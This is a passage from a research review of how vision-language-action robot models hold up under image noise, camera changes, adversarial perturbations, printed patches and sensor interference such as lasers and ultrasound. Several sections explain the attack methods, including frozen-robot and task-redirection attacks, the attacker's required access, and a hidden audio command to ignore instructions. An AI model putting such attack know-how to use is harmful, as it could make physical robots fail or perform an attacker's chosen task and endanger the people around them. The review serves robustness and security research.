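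Yan and colleagues report failure rates of around 50 percent for most kinds of noise but give none for clean images. OpenVLA's published results imply an average failure rate of 23.5 percent on clean images. Relative to that baseline, five of the six kinds of noise add 25 to 30 percentage points, and salt-and-pepper noise adds 61.

The averages also don't show where the failures occur. Even on clean images, OpenVLA fails nearly half the time on LIBERO-Long, against about 16 percent on average over the other three suites. With Gaussian noise, its failure rates on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal are only slightly above that average. Most of the additional failures are on LIBERO-Object, where the targets are groceries such as soup, butter and cream cheese. Noise may make the small packages hard to tell apart. If so, these are recognition failures, which an ordinary perception metric might well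 have detected.

Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white. The setting was 0.02, which normally means that 2 percent of pixels change. On a mid-grey image, this gives a PSNR of about 23 decibels, against about 19 for the Gaussian noise. The robot failed far more often with salt-and-pepper noise, even though the image is closer to the original by this measure.

Yan and colleagues ran only five trials per task, or at most 50 per suite, so the standard error of a single suite result can reach seven points. The effect of salt-and-pepper noise is much larger than that error, but most of the differences between the other kinds of noise are not. They also stopped each rollout after 200 control steps, which may have cut off some long tasks that would have succeeded.

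### Moved cameras and moved arms

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLA models and reported that task success fell from 95 percent to below 30 percent under "modest perturbations". The largest drops came from changes in the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting pose. Neither is a small change to an image, although the benchmark is often cited as evidence that VLA models fail under small changes.

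The viewpoint tests turn the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, move it up to twice as far away, or swing it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. These changes shift nearly every object in the image and can change which sides of the objects are visible. A different starting pose also changes the correct movement, so it does not count as a perturbation here. Failures under these conditions show that a model has trouble with new geometry. The success rates below, in percent, list these conditions separately from changes in image quality.

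| Model | Original | Blur, fog and glass distortion | Lighting | Viewpoint | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 19.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, two cameras | 97.1 | 76.7 | 85.8 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one camera | 95.3 | 51.4 | 68.2 | 16.8 | 43.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 25.3 | 59.1 | 4.3 | 50.3 |

Averaged over all ten models, a new viewpoint lowers task success by 62 points and a new starting pose lowers it by 60. Blur, fog and glass distortion, which Fei and colleagues group together as sensor noise, lower it by 40 points, and lighting changes lower it by 30. The image-quality losses are still large, but the tests range from slight blur to dense fog. The strongest motion blur has a radius of 35 pixels, which is much more than a small change.

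UniVLA is sensitive to image degradation in both benchmarks. It loses 70 points here, almost the largest drop of any model, and 5 pixels of motion blur nearly disabled it in the other. But the same published weights complete 95.2 percent of clean rollouts here and only 79.0 percent in *LIBERO-MOR*, so the test set-up alone can evidently shift a model's score by 16 points.

A second camera considerably reduces the loss in task success. Under blur and fog, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate falls by 20 percentage points with a wrist camera and 44 without one. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three models with wrist cameras completed between 43 and 67 percent of rollouts. When both views were black, success fell to nearly zero.

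LIBERO may also make some models look more tolerant of poor images than they are. Fei and colleagues found that several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target was moved. They conclude that the models had partly learned where the target usually is. A model that has learned where the bowl usually is needs less detail from the image, so a blurry frame may be enough. In a home, where the bowl could be anywhere, the same blur might do more harm. This is a guess, because the benchmark doesn't test blur and moved targets together.

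### Are noisy movements worse than noisy images?

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that VLA models tolerate image degradation. It tested 17 perturbations of images, instructions, surroundings and actions. π0 completed 96.0 percent of LIBERO rollouts on clean inputs, 93.7 percent under mild blur (a standard deviation of one pixel) and 94.3 percent under lighting that kept changing in brightness and direction. But colour jitter, a random change of up to 40 percent in properties such as brightness and contrast, lowered success to 61.7 percent.

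Only strong pixel noise greatly lowered task success. π0 still completed 51.4 percent of rollouts under noise with a standard deviation of 70, which makes an image look heavily speckled. It completed only 20.8 percent when a tenth of the pixels were turned black or white, consistent with the salt-and-pepper results for OpenVLA. OpenVLA was much weaker than π0 and completed only 0.8 percent of rollouts under the strong pixel noise.

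Small errors in the robot's movements did more harm. Guo and colleagues measured each disturbance as a percentage of the largest possible value. Action noise of 2.5 percent cut π0's success rate to 52.4 percent, and at 5 percent π0 failed completely. They conclude from this that actions are more fragile than images or instructions.

The percentages don't allow a fair comparison between images and actions, though. An error in a motor command moves the arm directly, while a random error in one pixel affects only a tiny part of the image, and many such errors cancel out when the vision encoder combines neighbouring pixels. The size of the action noise is also unclear. Noise of 0.1 supposedly stops the model altogether, but in another test in the same paper, the model still succeeds 31.4 percent of the time with Gaussian action noise that has a standard deviation of 0.3.

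*LIBERO-MOR* reports the opposite result, with visual perturbations lowering success more than action perturbations. Its seven models kept an average of 55.4 percent of their clean success under visual perturbations and 60.8 percent under action perturbations. Action noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 left π0.5 at 68.5 percent, only a few points below its result at 0.01. Whether visual or action perturbations do more harm depends largely on the model and on the perturbation strengths the researchers choose.

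In Guo and colleagues' action tests, π0 succeeded 63.5 percent of the time with random noise of up to 0.04 in either direction, but only 23.0 percent of the time with a constant offset of 0.03. Random errors partly cancel over a rollout, while a constant offset pushes the arm the same way at every step. An image corruption could therefore make a task fail by shifting the model's actions slightly but always in the same direction. Guo and colleagues added the offset directly to the actions, so they didn't test whether any image corruption causes such a shift.

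### Several changes at once

A real camera can be slightly blurred, badly exposed and knocked out of position at the same time. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of perturbations on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each pair. If two perturbations acted independently and each alone left 80 percent of the original success rate, together they would leave 64 percent. The model consistently did worse on pairs than it would have if the effects were independent.

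*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combined visual changes with altered layouts and disturbed control. It scored 12 models by how much of their unperturbed performance remained, on a scale where 100 means no loss. The average score over three combinations was 9.3, ranging from 16.5 for the combination drawn from one category of perturbation to 2.9 for the one drawn from all three categories.

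These scores reflect severe conditions rather than typical robot use, because Xiao and colleagues chose combinations that strongly harmed the two best models without making them fail completely. The base tasks were also new to the models, which completed an average of only 22.3 percent of them without any perturbation, so the weakest models' robustness scores are based on very few successes. The drop can't be attributed to image quality alone, because the combinations across categories include changes to the scene or the robot's control.

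### Could the models still recognise the objects?

The results above measure closed-loop success and include no recognition scores for the same degraded images, so they don't show directly that a model could still recognise the bowl when it failed to pick it up. *VLA-GAUGE* labels one group of tasks "visual perception" but scores them by whether the robot completes the task, so a poor grasp counts the same as a failure to see the object.

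Strong degradation probably impairs recognition too. Pixel noise with a standard deviation of 70 or near darkness could easily make a detector miss a small object. A detector would probably still find most of the objects under light compression or 5 pixels of blur, but the studies don't test this.

Comparing models gives some indirect evidence about whether blur removes the information needed for a task. With 15 pixels of motion blur, TBD-VLA completed 64.5 percent of rollouts and GR00T N1.7 completed 53.0 percent, while π0.5 completed 0.5 percent on the same tasks. The blurred images and the robot's other inputs must have contained enough information for many of these tasks, even though π0.5 couldn't use it.

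TBD-VLA may have relied on inputs other than the cameras, since its success fell to 0.5 percent when Chen and colleagues removed the joint readings. GR00T N1.7 is a better example because it still completed 64.5 percent of rollouts without joint readings. But we can't infer from its success what π0.5 could recognise. Researchers would have to test π0.5's recognition on the same blurred frames.

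## How much more harm does a perturbation of the same size do when it is optimised?

An optimised perturbation can make a robot fail nearly every task at a size where random noise has no measurable effect. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator, using the same L-infinity bound for both.

### The same bound, with and without aim

OpenVLA fails 23.5 percent of rollouts on clean images. The table gives its average failure rate, in percent, over the four LIBERO suites. The last column shows a variant that puts more of the change in the parts of the image where the vision encoder's attention is strongest.

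| L-infinity bound | Random noise | Optimised | Optimised, weighted by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 24.3 | 39.2 | 47.4 |
| 4/255 | 25.2 | 90.7 | 92.4 |
| 8/255 | 23.9 | 100 | 100 |

Each suite has its own fine-tuned version of OpenVLA and 500 rollouts per condition, so each average covers about 2,000 rollouts and has a standard error of about one percentage point. None of the random-noise results differs clearly from the clean one. The clean rates match those that OpenVLA's developers published, and two of them, 15.3 and 46.3 percent, can't come from exactly 500 rollouts, so Zhang and colleagues probably reused the published rates instead of measuring them again. This hardly matters, because the random-noise runs are themselves a good baseline.

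The attacker in this study has the weights of the vision encoder and the projector but can't see inside the language backbone. The attacker therefore optimises a small image change to make the projected features as different as possible from those of the clean image, starting again with every new frame. The changed features lead to wrong movements, even though the robot's actions aren't part of the optimisation objective.

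The study measured closed-loop failure but no perception metric, so its result is limited evidence about perception. The attack distorts features that the model would also need to recognise objects, so the model's own recognition probably suffers too. A separate detector might still find every object in the same frames, but nobody ran one.

The paper also gives two failure rates at 4/255, 100 percent in its main results and 90.7 percent in the comparison above. The difference comes from the number of optimisation steps. The main results used six, while the comparison used two at 2/255, four at 4/255 and eight at 8/255. Because the smaller perturbations were optimised for fewer steps, the 39 percent failure rate at 2/255 may understate the harm a perturbation of that size can do.

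Random noise also tends to change pixels less than an optimised perturbation with the same limit. Its values are spread evenly across the allowed range, whereas optimisation tends to push values to the limit. But this can't explain the gap in failures. Random noise at 8/255 changes pixel values by a root-mean-square of 4.6 steps and does no harm. An optimised perturbation at 4/255 can change them by at most 4 steps, yet it makes OpenVLA fail nine times out of ten.

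At 2/255, optimising the perturbation raises the failure rate in every task suite, by 13 to 19 percentage points compared with random noise. The failures under strong Gaussian noise, by contrast, were concentrated on LIBERO-Object.

### Adding up 150,528 tiny changes

A simple linear model shows how optimising a perturbation can make it so much more harmful. Suppose one number in the robot's action, such as the gripper's sideways movement, is a weighted sum of all d pixel values. Every weight has the same size w but may be positive or negative, and each pixel value may change by at most ε.

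An attacker who knows the signs raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one. Each change then moves the output by εw in the same direction, and the total is

worst-case shift = εdw

If the sign of each change is random instead, about half of the changes push the output one way and half push it the other way. They mostly cancel out. Each contributes a variance of (εw)², the variances of independent changes add up to d(εw)², and the typical shift is the square root of that sum:

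typical random shift = ε√d · w

The worst-case shift is √d times the typical random shift, where d is the number of values in the image. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the ratio is about 388. If random noise moved the gripper's target by a tenth of a millimetre, the worst perturbation of the same size would move it by 3.9 centimetres. For noise spread evenly between the limits, as in *ADVLA*, the ratio is √3 times as large, about 670.

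In this model, sensor noise has a negligible chance of producing the worst-case shift, since even a shift one tenth as large is 39 standard deviations from the mean.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) made the core of this argument for image classifiers. As inputs are added, the limit on the change to each one stays the same, but the combined effect of the changes grows. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) formalised this as a theorem in *Robustness of classifiers*. They measured a perturbation by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and asked how long it must be to change a classifier's label. For a linear classifier, random noise must be roughly √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation, even if the weights differ in size. The same holds for a non-linear classifier if the boundary between two labels is nearly flat.

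The constant in front of √d depends on what counts as harm. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) counts random noise as harmful once it changes the label 1% of the time. For a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, where √d is 50, the paper finds a ratio of at least 15.

Fawzi and colleagues also considered perturbations that are only partly optimised. If an attacker can search only a random 1 percent of the possible directions, the perturbation has to be just ten times as long as the worst-case one, compared with about 400 times for pure noise on the large photographs they used. Their experiments on four image classifiers agreed with such predictions to within about 10 percent on average.

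The cancellation depends on pixels changing independently. Ordinary corruptions such as blur or a shift in exposure change neighbouring pixels together, so their effects may not cancel. This may partly explain why a few pixels of motion blur nearly disabled UniVLA, while much heavier changes of other kinds left some models almost unaffected. No study has tested this explanation on a VLA model.

### Closer to 15 than to 388

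Real networks differ from the linear model in several ways, and the practical advantage of optimising a perturbation seems to be smaller than √d. A rough estimate comes from comparing the sizes of random and optimised perturbations that do similar harm. In tests by Yan and colleagues, OpenVLA failed 48.5 percent of the time under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30 steps, and 47.4 percent of the time under an attention-weighted perturbation limited to 2 steps, a size ratio of about 15. Under the linear model, this noise should have done no more harm than an optimised change of less than a tenth of one step.

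The estimate is crude, because the test by Yan and colleagues was small and two steps of optimisation probably don't find the worst perturbation. Noise of that strength also hides detail in the image, so the robot may fail for a reason that the linear model leaves out.

Some parts of the image also evidently matter much more to OpenVLA than others. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of their attack that optimised the change only in the tenth or so of the image with the strongest attention. If all inputs had equal weight, changing a tenth of them would produce a tenth of the shift, but the failure rate at 2/255 was 39.1 percent, almost the same as with the whole image. Their attention maps are brightest around the robot's arm, which fits the earlier result that covering the region around the gripper and the target nearly always made π0.5 fail.

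Networks aren't linear near the image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly how image classifiers behave along straight lines leading away from a picture. The picture and its optimised counterpart lay in different linear pieces of the network, which wouldn't happen if the linear account were literally true. The network also changed its behaviour more often in the optimised direction than in random ones. The paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation. It does at least refute the assumption of local linearity, but many aligned changes can still add up in a nonlinear network.

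The effect on a VLA model's actions also levels off as the perturbation grows. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, optimised perturbations with full access to OpenVLA, using recorded LIBERO frames. The average action deviation was 0.72 at 2/255 and 0.92 at 16/255, an increase of 28 percent for a bound eight times as large. The deviation was already large at the smallest bound, since each number in the clean actions typically varied by only 0.13 to 0.19. Tai used ten optimisation steps, which supports the suspicion that using two steps at 2/255 understates the harm. These were single predictions, though, and no robot carried them out.

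LIBERO gives no partial credit, so the failure rate doesn't grow in proportion to the error. In *ADVLA*, doubling the bound from 2/255 to 4/255 raised the additional failures from 15 percentage points to 66. Random noise added almost no failures, so the ratio of failures added by the optimised perturbation to those added by noise would be meaningless.

The gap can be much smaller in other models. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) tested two world-action models with perturbations of about 8/255. Random noise lowered success from 98 percent to between 71 and 75 percent, while perturbations optimised with full access to the model lowered it to between 49 and 53 percent.

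### Images that stop the robot

An attacker can aim for a particular behaviour as well as for any failure. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for images that make a model output a "stop" or "do nothing" token whatever the user asks for. The attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know the user's exact instruction. The table gives the percentage of images perturbed at 4/255 that produced this output. SpatialVLA is a VLA model with added information about 3D positions.

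| Model | Random noise | Optimised for one wording | Optimised for many wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 8.3 | 17.0 | 95.4 |
| SpatialVLA | 0.0 | 20.1 | 73.3 |
| π0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 59.8 |

The perturbations in the middle column have the same size limit and number of image-optimisation steps as those in the last column, but they mostly fail when the wording of the instruction changes. A developer who tested π0 with only this weaker attack might conclude that it was safe.

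The effect of an optimised perturbation still depends on its size. On SpatialVLA, hardly any adversarial images worked at 1/255, while more than 95 percent did at 8/255. Task failure on OpenVLA follows a similar pattern: the attack has little effect at the smallest bound and almost always succeeds a few steps higher.

The "π0" in these results is probably π0-FAST, a version that outputs actions as tokens. The original π0 has no token for ending an action sequence, and *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists identical scores under the name π0-FAST.

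Wang and colleagues argue that a frozen robot is easy to mistake for one that is on standby or has finished its task. They also point out that a wrong movement changes the camera's view, which can spoil the perturbation, while a still robot keeps seeing the same scene. This is plausible, but they scored the model's output on individual images and did not measure closed-loop success or whether people would recognise the failure. How long a robot would stay frozen is therefore an open question.

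### Images that change the task

Redirection is harder, because the robot has to complete a whole task that the user didn't ask for. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested redirection with a method called TRACO in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*. In one case, the user tells the robot to put cream cheese in a bowl, and the attacker wants it to turn on the stove.

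With optimised perturbations of size 8/255, the robot completed the attacker's task in 85.2 percent of rollouts on average, and in 75.9 percent when objects were in positions not used in the optimisation. With random noise of the same size, the averages were 0.1 and 0 percent. Ye and colleagues tested five models, with five pairs of tasks and 250 rollouts per model for each set of layouts. On new layouts, the optimised attack's success rate ranged from 45.2 percent for a model that outputs action tokens to 93.6 percent for one with NVIDIA's GR00T design.

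The attacker computes one of these perturbations for each model and pair of tasks, then adds it to every image, whereas the perturbations in *ADVLA* change from frame to frame. Rewording the user's instruction made little difference.

The study also shows that scoring actions on recorded frames can be misleading. One way to redirect a robot is to record it doing the attacker's task, then look for a perturbation that makes the model reproduce the recorded actions. In one scene, three perturbations optimised this way matched the recorded actions more closely than TRACO's did, but all three failed when the robot ran, while TRACO's succeeded.

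The recording shows only the positions the arm passed through in a successful run. Under the perturbation, the arm soon ends up somewhere else, where the recorded action may no longer be the right one. A low average error can also hide one decisive mistake. If the gripper misses the object, the task fails even if the later placing movement is nearly perfect.

The averages show the same pattern as that single scene. Perturbations optimised on recordings redirected the robot in 46.9 percent of rollouts, against 85.2 percent for TRACO, which uses feedback from runs. In a separate comparison on new layouts, Ye and colleagues measured the error on frames from the perturbed runs. Updating the optimisation with such frames reduced this error by 30 percent, and redirection rose from 35.2 to 54.8 percent. Action deviation can therefore be informative if it is measured where the robot actually goes,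 but when measured only on recorded frames, as in Tai's experiment, it is a poor indicator of whether a task will fail.

### What the attacker needs

An attacker needs access to the image data after it leaves the camera to apply any of these perturbations. The attacker in *ADVLA* must also compute a new perturbation for every frame, and each optimisation step takes about 0.06 seconds on a high-end graphics card.

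Most of the attacks also need the target model's weights. *ADVLA* needs only the encoder and projector. The original SigLIP and DINOv2 encoders are public, but OpenVLA's developers retrained them, and Zhang and colleagues used the retrained versions. They didn't test whether the attack would work with the public originals.

Tai also tried a black-box attack on OpenVLA, at 8/255 with 200 queries per attack. The average action deviation was between 0.40 and 0.58 depending on the suite, which is less than with full access but well above the normal variation of a single action number. Reusing a perturbation on a different model seems harder. When Ye and colleagues moved patches from one version of the InstructVLA model to another, the robot ended up doing the attacker's task in at most 12 percent of rollouts.

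The harm an attack does depends heavily on the model, and the most extreme results come from an old one, OpenVLA. *AttackVLA* compares the same attacks on three models and finds OpenVLA the most vulnerable and π0-FAST the least. One patch attack made OpenVLA fail every rollout, while π0-FAST failed 24.8 percent, including some rollouts it would have failed without the attack. *AttackVLA* attributes the difference to OpenVLA's simple division of each action number into bins, but the models differ in many other ways, and no experiment isolates the effect of binning.

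TRACO's high success rates show that the problem extends beyond OpenVLA. Its five LIBERO models use newer language backbones and generate actions in different ways, including flow matching and direct regression. They are still open research models with about three or four billion parameters, and several only follow the published designs of π0 and GR00T. None of these studies tested π0.7 or GR00T 2.

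## Do these failures occur on physical robots?

Printed patterns and interference with cameras have both made real robot arms fail, in some experiments nearly every time. However, the results above for faint changes across the whole image come from simulators and recorded frames. Such changes are hard to reproduce physically, so researchers who test real robots mostly use clearly visible patterns.

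### Why faint patterns rarely survive printing

A 4/255 perturbation printed on a tablecloth would work only if each small change reached the right pixel with the right sign. If the camera sat slightly to one side, the pattern would shift by a few pixels, and its signs would no longer match those needed to change the model's output. It would then act much like random noise, which had no measurable effect on OpenVLA at this size. A camera on the robot's wrist moves constantly, so the pattern would rarely line up.

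The lens also weakens the pattern, because slight blur averages neighbouring pixels. If their changes are independent, averaging nine of them shrinks a typical change from 4 steps to about 1.3. Dim light shrinks the change further, and a small error in the printed colour can be larger than the perturbation. Sensor noise probably weakens the pattern less, because its errors mostly cancel out. An attacker is also limited to printing on surfaces in the scene, whereas the digital attacks can change every pixel, including those that show the robot's own arm.

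A patch avoids most of these problems because its colours are strong and its shapes are many pixels wide. It can still work despite some blur, a change of lighting or a slightly different camera angle.

### Printed patches on robot arms

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024; ICCV 2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues added a colourful patch covering 5 percent of the image, without hiding the objects or the robot. In the simulator, the strongest patch made OpenVLA fail every rollout in all four LIBERO suites. The failure rate was 23.5 percent without a patch and 28.3 percent with random noise.

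Some of these results are labelled "physical" but come from the same simulator. For those, Wang and colleagues optimised the patches on recordings of real robots and pasted them into simulated images. The strongest patch again caused 100 percent failure, even though the simulated scenes were very different from the recordings used to make it.

A wrong action doesn't always ruin the task. Patches that pushed the gripper's movement along the x-axis towards zero caused a failure rate of 97.8 percent on LIBERO-Object. Patches that did the same to one of its rotations, which many of these tasks don't need, caused a rate of only 37.4 percent.

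The physical trials used a UR10e, an industrial arm, with one fixed webcam. The tasks included putting a carrot on a plate and turning a pot upright. Over 100 trials, about 43 percent of attempts failed with the printed patch in view. Wang and colleagues included only tasks that the model could do without the patch, so a general inability to do the tasks explains few of these failures. But they report no trials with an unoptimised printed pattern, so some of the failures may have occurred because an unfamiliar object was in view, whatever was printed on it.

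*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a larger effect. On a PiPER arm, a printed patch cut success from 72 to 23 percent, averaged over three tasks with 100 trials per condition, a drop far too large to be chance. The camera's position varied between trials, so the patch didn't depend on one exact view. An attacker also may not need to see the whole task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) made a fixed patch using only the opening part of a run and report that it significantly reduced success in simulation and on real robots.

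Redirecting a real robot seems harder than making it fail. Ye and colleagues report that a printed version of TRACO got the arm to pick up the attacker's chosen object in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for a simpler attack.

### One patch for several models

The patches in the ICCV study transferred poorly to LLaRA, a different VLA model, raising its failure rate by at most 15 percentage points. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) got much better transfer in *One Patch, Many Policies*. They optimised a patch on FastWAM, a world-action model, and used it unchanged on four other models without access to their weights. The patch is a 25 cm square that lies on the table under an object the robot has to pick up.

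The table gives simulated success rates in percent, with 400 rollouts per model and condition. LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are also world-action models.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.3 | 32.5 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 36.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 38.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 50.0 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 26.0 |

The random patch alone lowers performance by 7 to 33 points, so a study without this control would overstate the harm caused by optimisation. The optimised patch still does far more damage than the random one on every model, including two that don't predict future frames.

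The patch's effect also depends on its position. When Liu and colleagues moved the optimised patch to the centre of the table, π0's success rate rose to 50.5 percent, and the other models reached 75 to 81 percent. In six tasks with two objects to move, they put the patch under the second one. The robots failed 293 of 300 rollouts, but in 265 of those failures they had already handled the first object correctly. At least in these tasks, the patch therefore mainly disrupts handling of the object on top of it and doesn't disable the whole model.

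Liu and colleagues also report that printed versions of the patches disrupted a real robot, but they don't give the number of trials or the success rates for this test in the main text.

### Pictures that look ordinary

Most optimised patches look like coloured noise and would probably seem odd on a kitchen table. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) started from a normal picture and used a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to keep the patch looking natural during optimisation. Their black-box version needs only the robot's predicted actions, but it uses about 200,000 queries per patch.

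In simulation, OpenVLA failed 86.0 percent of rollouts with this version, 39.5 percent with the original, unoptimised picture, and 23.5 percent without a patch. The original picture affected π0-FAST less, raising its failure rate from 14.5 to 20.8 percent, but π0-FAST failed every rollout with the optimised one. With full access to OpenVLA, patches covering up to 1 percent of the image did modest harm, while those covering 2 percent caused a 77 percent failure rate.

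Han and colleagues tested the patch on a real Franka arm while the arm was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the printed patch came into view, resumed when they removed it and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stops, since nothing else changed. But they report only this one task and give no trial count or success rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how reliably the patch works.

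A picture can cause failures without optimised content. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) placed barcodes, QR codes and everyday pictures on a simulated table and searched only for the most harmful position. π0.5 failed 4 percent of rollouts without a picture, 12 percent with one in a random position and 46 percent with one in the worst position they found. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 4.7, 21 and 56 percent.

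The pictures seem to do the most harm only in quite specific positions. On LIBERO-Spatial, π0.5's failure rate fell from 75 to 17 percent when the pictures were spread ten times more widely around the worst area. A stray cereal box is therefore much more likely to have the smaller effect. *Eva-VLA* also includes trials on a real Piper arm, but its main text gives examples of failures rather than success rates.

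### Lasers, ultrasound and electromagnetic interference

An attacker can also change the image without access to the robot's computer by interfering with the camera. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested six kinds of interference. A laser can blind the sensor or add coloured stripes, and a projector can cast false images. Electromagnetic interference can also add stripes, or join parts of different frames. Ultrasound can blur the picture by disturbing the camera's image stabiliser.

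Lu and colleagues simulated these effects on LIBERO at three strengths. For the physical tests, they retrained models on an hour of recordings to pick up and place a block, then ran them on a Franka Panda arm with two cameras. The table compares average simulated success at the highest strength with the number of successes in ten real trials.

| Interference | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT, real | π0, simulated | π0, real |
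|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 8/10 | 94% | 10/10 |
| Laser blinding | 48% | 0/10 | 53% | 0/10 |
| Projected light | 93% | 1/10 | 91% | 1/10 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 96% | 0/10 | 93% | 6/10 |
| Joined frames | 66% | 0/10 | 76% | 0/10 |
| Laser stripes | 83% | 0/10 | 76% | 3/10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 45% | 0/10 | 61% | 1/10 |

Across all four models, the real robot succeeded in 33 of 40 trials without interference and in 12 of 240 with it. Lu and colleagues see strong alignment between the simulated and real results. Interference did cause failures in both settings, but at widely different rates. Projected light barely affected OpenVLA-OFT and π0 in simulation, yet it made nearly all their attempts on the real robot fail.

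The real interference may have been stronger than the simulated version, or an hour of training data may have left the models fragile. LIBERO's predictable layouts may also have made the simulated robots look too robust. The experiments don't separate these explanations. With only ten trials per condition, a robot with a true success rate of 25 percent would fail all ten about 6 percent of the time.

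Lu and colleagues also attacked the microphone that received the user's instructions. Inaudible noise that blocked the instruction reduced π0 from ten successes to none but left OpenVLA-OFT with seven. A hidden command to ignore the instruction and stay still left π0 with nine successes and OpenVLA-OFT with none. Robustness to one kind of interference therefore seems to be a poor predictor of robustness to another, even when both affect the same sensor.

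During the attacks, the robot dropped objects, hit its surroundings, grasped the wrong things and moved erratically. Researchers ran all of these trials in laboratories, often with special equipment pointed at the robot, so the failure rates don't show how often a deployed robot would fail this way.

### Is a patch a small perturbation?

A patch covers little of the image but is a large change by most other measures. On a mid-grey image, a patch of random colours over 5 percent of the area gives a PSNR of about 24 decibels, compared with 36 for a 4/255 change to every pixel (lower values mean more distortion). People can easily see the patch, and a detector trained to find patches might flag it. So successful patch attacks on real robots don't confirm that nearly invisible changes would also work on them.

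Patches are in one way better evidence about perception and action than blur or darkness. Blur can remove detail the robot needs, whereas a patch beside a mug leaves the mug's pixels unchanged. A separate object detector would probably still find the mug, but the ICCV study, *One Patch, Many Policies*, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, *Eva-VLA* and *Phantom Menace* report no recognition test on the disturbed scenes. Han and colleagues compared patches using SSIM and other image-quality scores, which don't test recognition.

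Some papers infer what the model perceived from how the robot moved. *Eva-VLA* attributes incomplete grasps under harmful lighting to degraded object recognition without measuring recognition, although a model that recognises an object can still reach for the wrong point. Lu and colleagues write that objects typically remain discernible under projected light and coloured stripes, but they didn't measure this either. With projected light, the four models succeeded in only 2 of 40 real trials. Running an object detector on the camera frames from those trials would have shown whether the block was still recognisable when the robot failed to pick it up.

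## Can the action change while the model's account of the scene stays the same?

In several experiments, a model's actions changed drastically while its written explanation or predicted video stayed the same or nearly the same. These results are the closest researchers have come to observing a wrong action alongside intact perception. But explanations and predicted videos are indirect signs of what a model has recognised, and both can look normal for reasons other than correct recognition. Models also act wrongly on clean images of things they seem to recognise, so a perturbation may not cause the whole gap between recognition and action.

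### The right object, but not the task

In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several robot models on 50 simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. For each rollout, they recorded whether the gripper came within a small distance of the object it had to pick up, whether it grasped the object, and whether the robot finished the task. They counted a close approach as a correct intention.

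The image quality stayed the same throughout. The tasks differed in how familiar the objects were, how the instruction was worded and how many distracting objects were nearby. The unmodified tasks served as the control. The table gives percentages of rollouts. One version of π0 started from the released robot weights, and the other learned control from a single robot dataset. Magma is a VLA model that was also trained on general image and language data.

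| Model | Original tasks: approached | Original tasks: completed | All tasks: approached | All tasks: grasped | All tasks: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, from released weights | 99.0 | 47.6 | 84.5 | 54.4 | 30.4 |
| π0, single dataset | 100 | 68.1 | 89.5 | 66.7 | 48.9 |
| Magma | 96.5 | 29.2 | 85.4 | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| SpatialVLA | 100 | 39.6 | 69.6 | 41.3 | 21.5 |

Fang and colleagues write that most of these models approach the right object 80 to 100 percent of the time in all categories, but their results include much lower figures. SpatialVLA approached the right object in only 17.7 percent of rollouts when both the object and its destination were unfamiliar. The π0 version with released weights did so in 38.9 percent when the instruction required common sense and distracting objects were on the table.

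Even on the original tasks, π0 with released weights failed more than half the time after heading for the right object. It completed about 48 tasks for every 100 correct approaches. Across the whole suite, which includes unfamiliar conditions, that fell to 36.

A close approach is also weak evidence that the model recognised the object, because the gripper needs to pass near it only once and the original scenes contain just the object and its destination. Octo Base, an older and smaller robot model, came close to the right object in 74.7 percent of the original rollouts but completed the task in only 8.3 percent. The measure also does not cover the destination. When the destination was unfamiliar, π0 with released weights approached the right object every time and completed 24.4 percent of the tasks, but it may not have recognised where the object had to go.

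One result suggests that recognition and movement are hard to separate in these models. Changing only the destination altered how often a model grasped the same object, by as much as 40 percent, although the grasp should have been the same.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tests this more directly by intervening inside the model. With the target object moved away from its usual place, π0.5 reached it in 29 of 200 rollouts. Blocking the route by which the object's name and the image together influence the action reduced this number to zero. Blocking the direct route from the instruction to the action raised it from 29 to 64. So π0.5 does use the image to locate the object, but the instruction also triggers a habit of reaching for the place where the object stood in training, and the robot often follows that habit instead. Even without the direct route, the robot missed the target in 136 rollouts,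 so the habit can't explain every failure.

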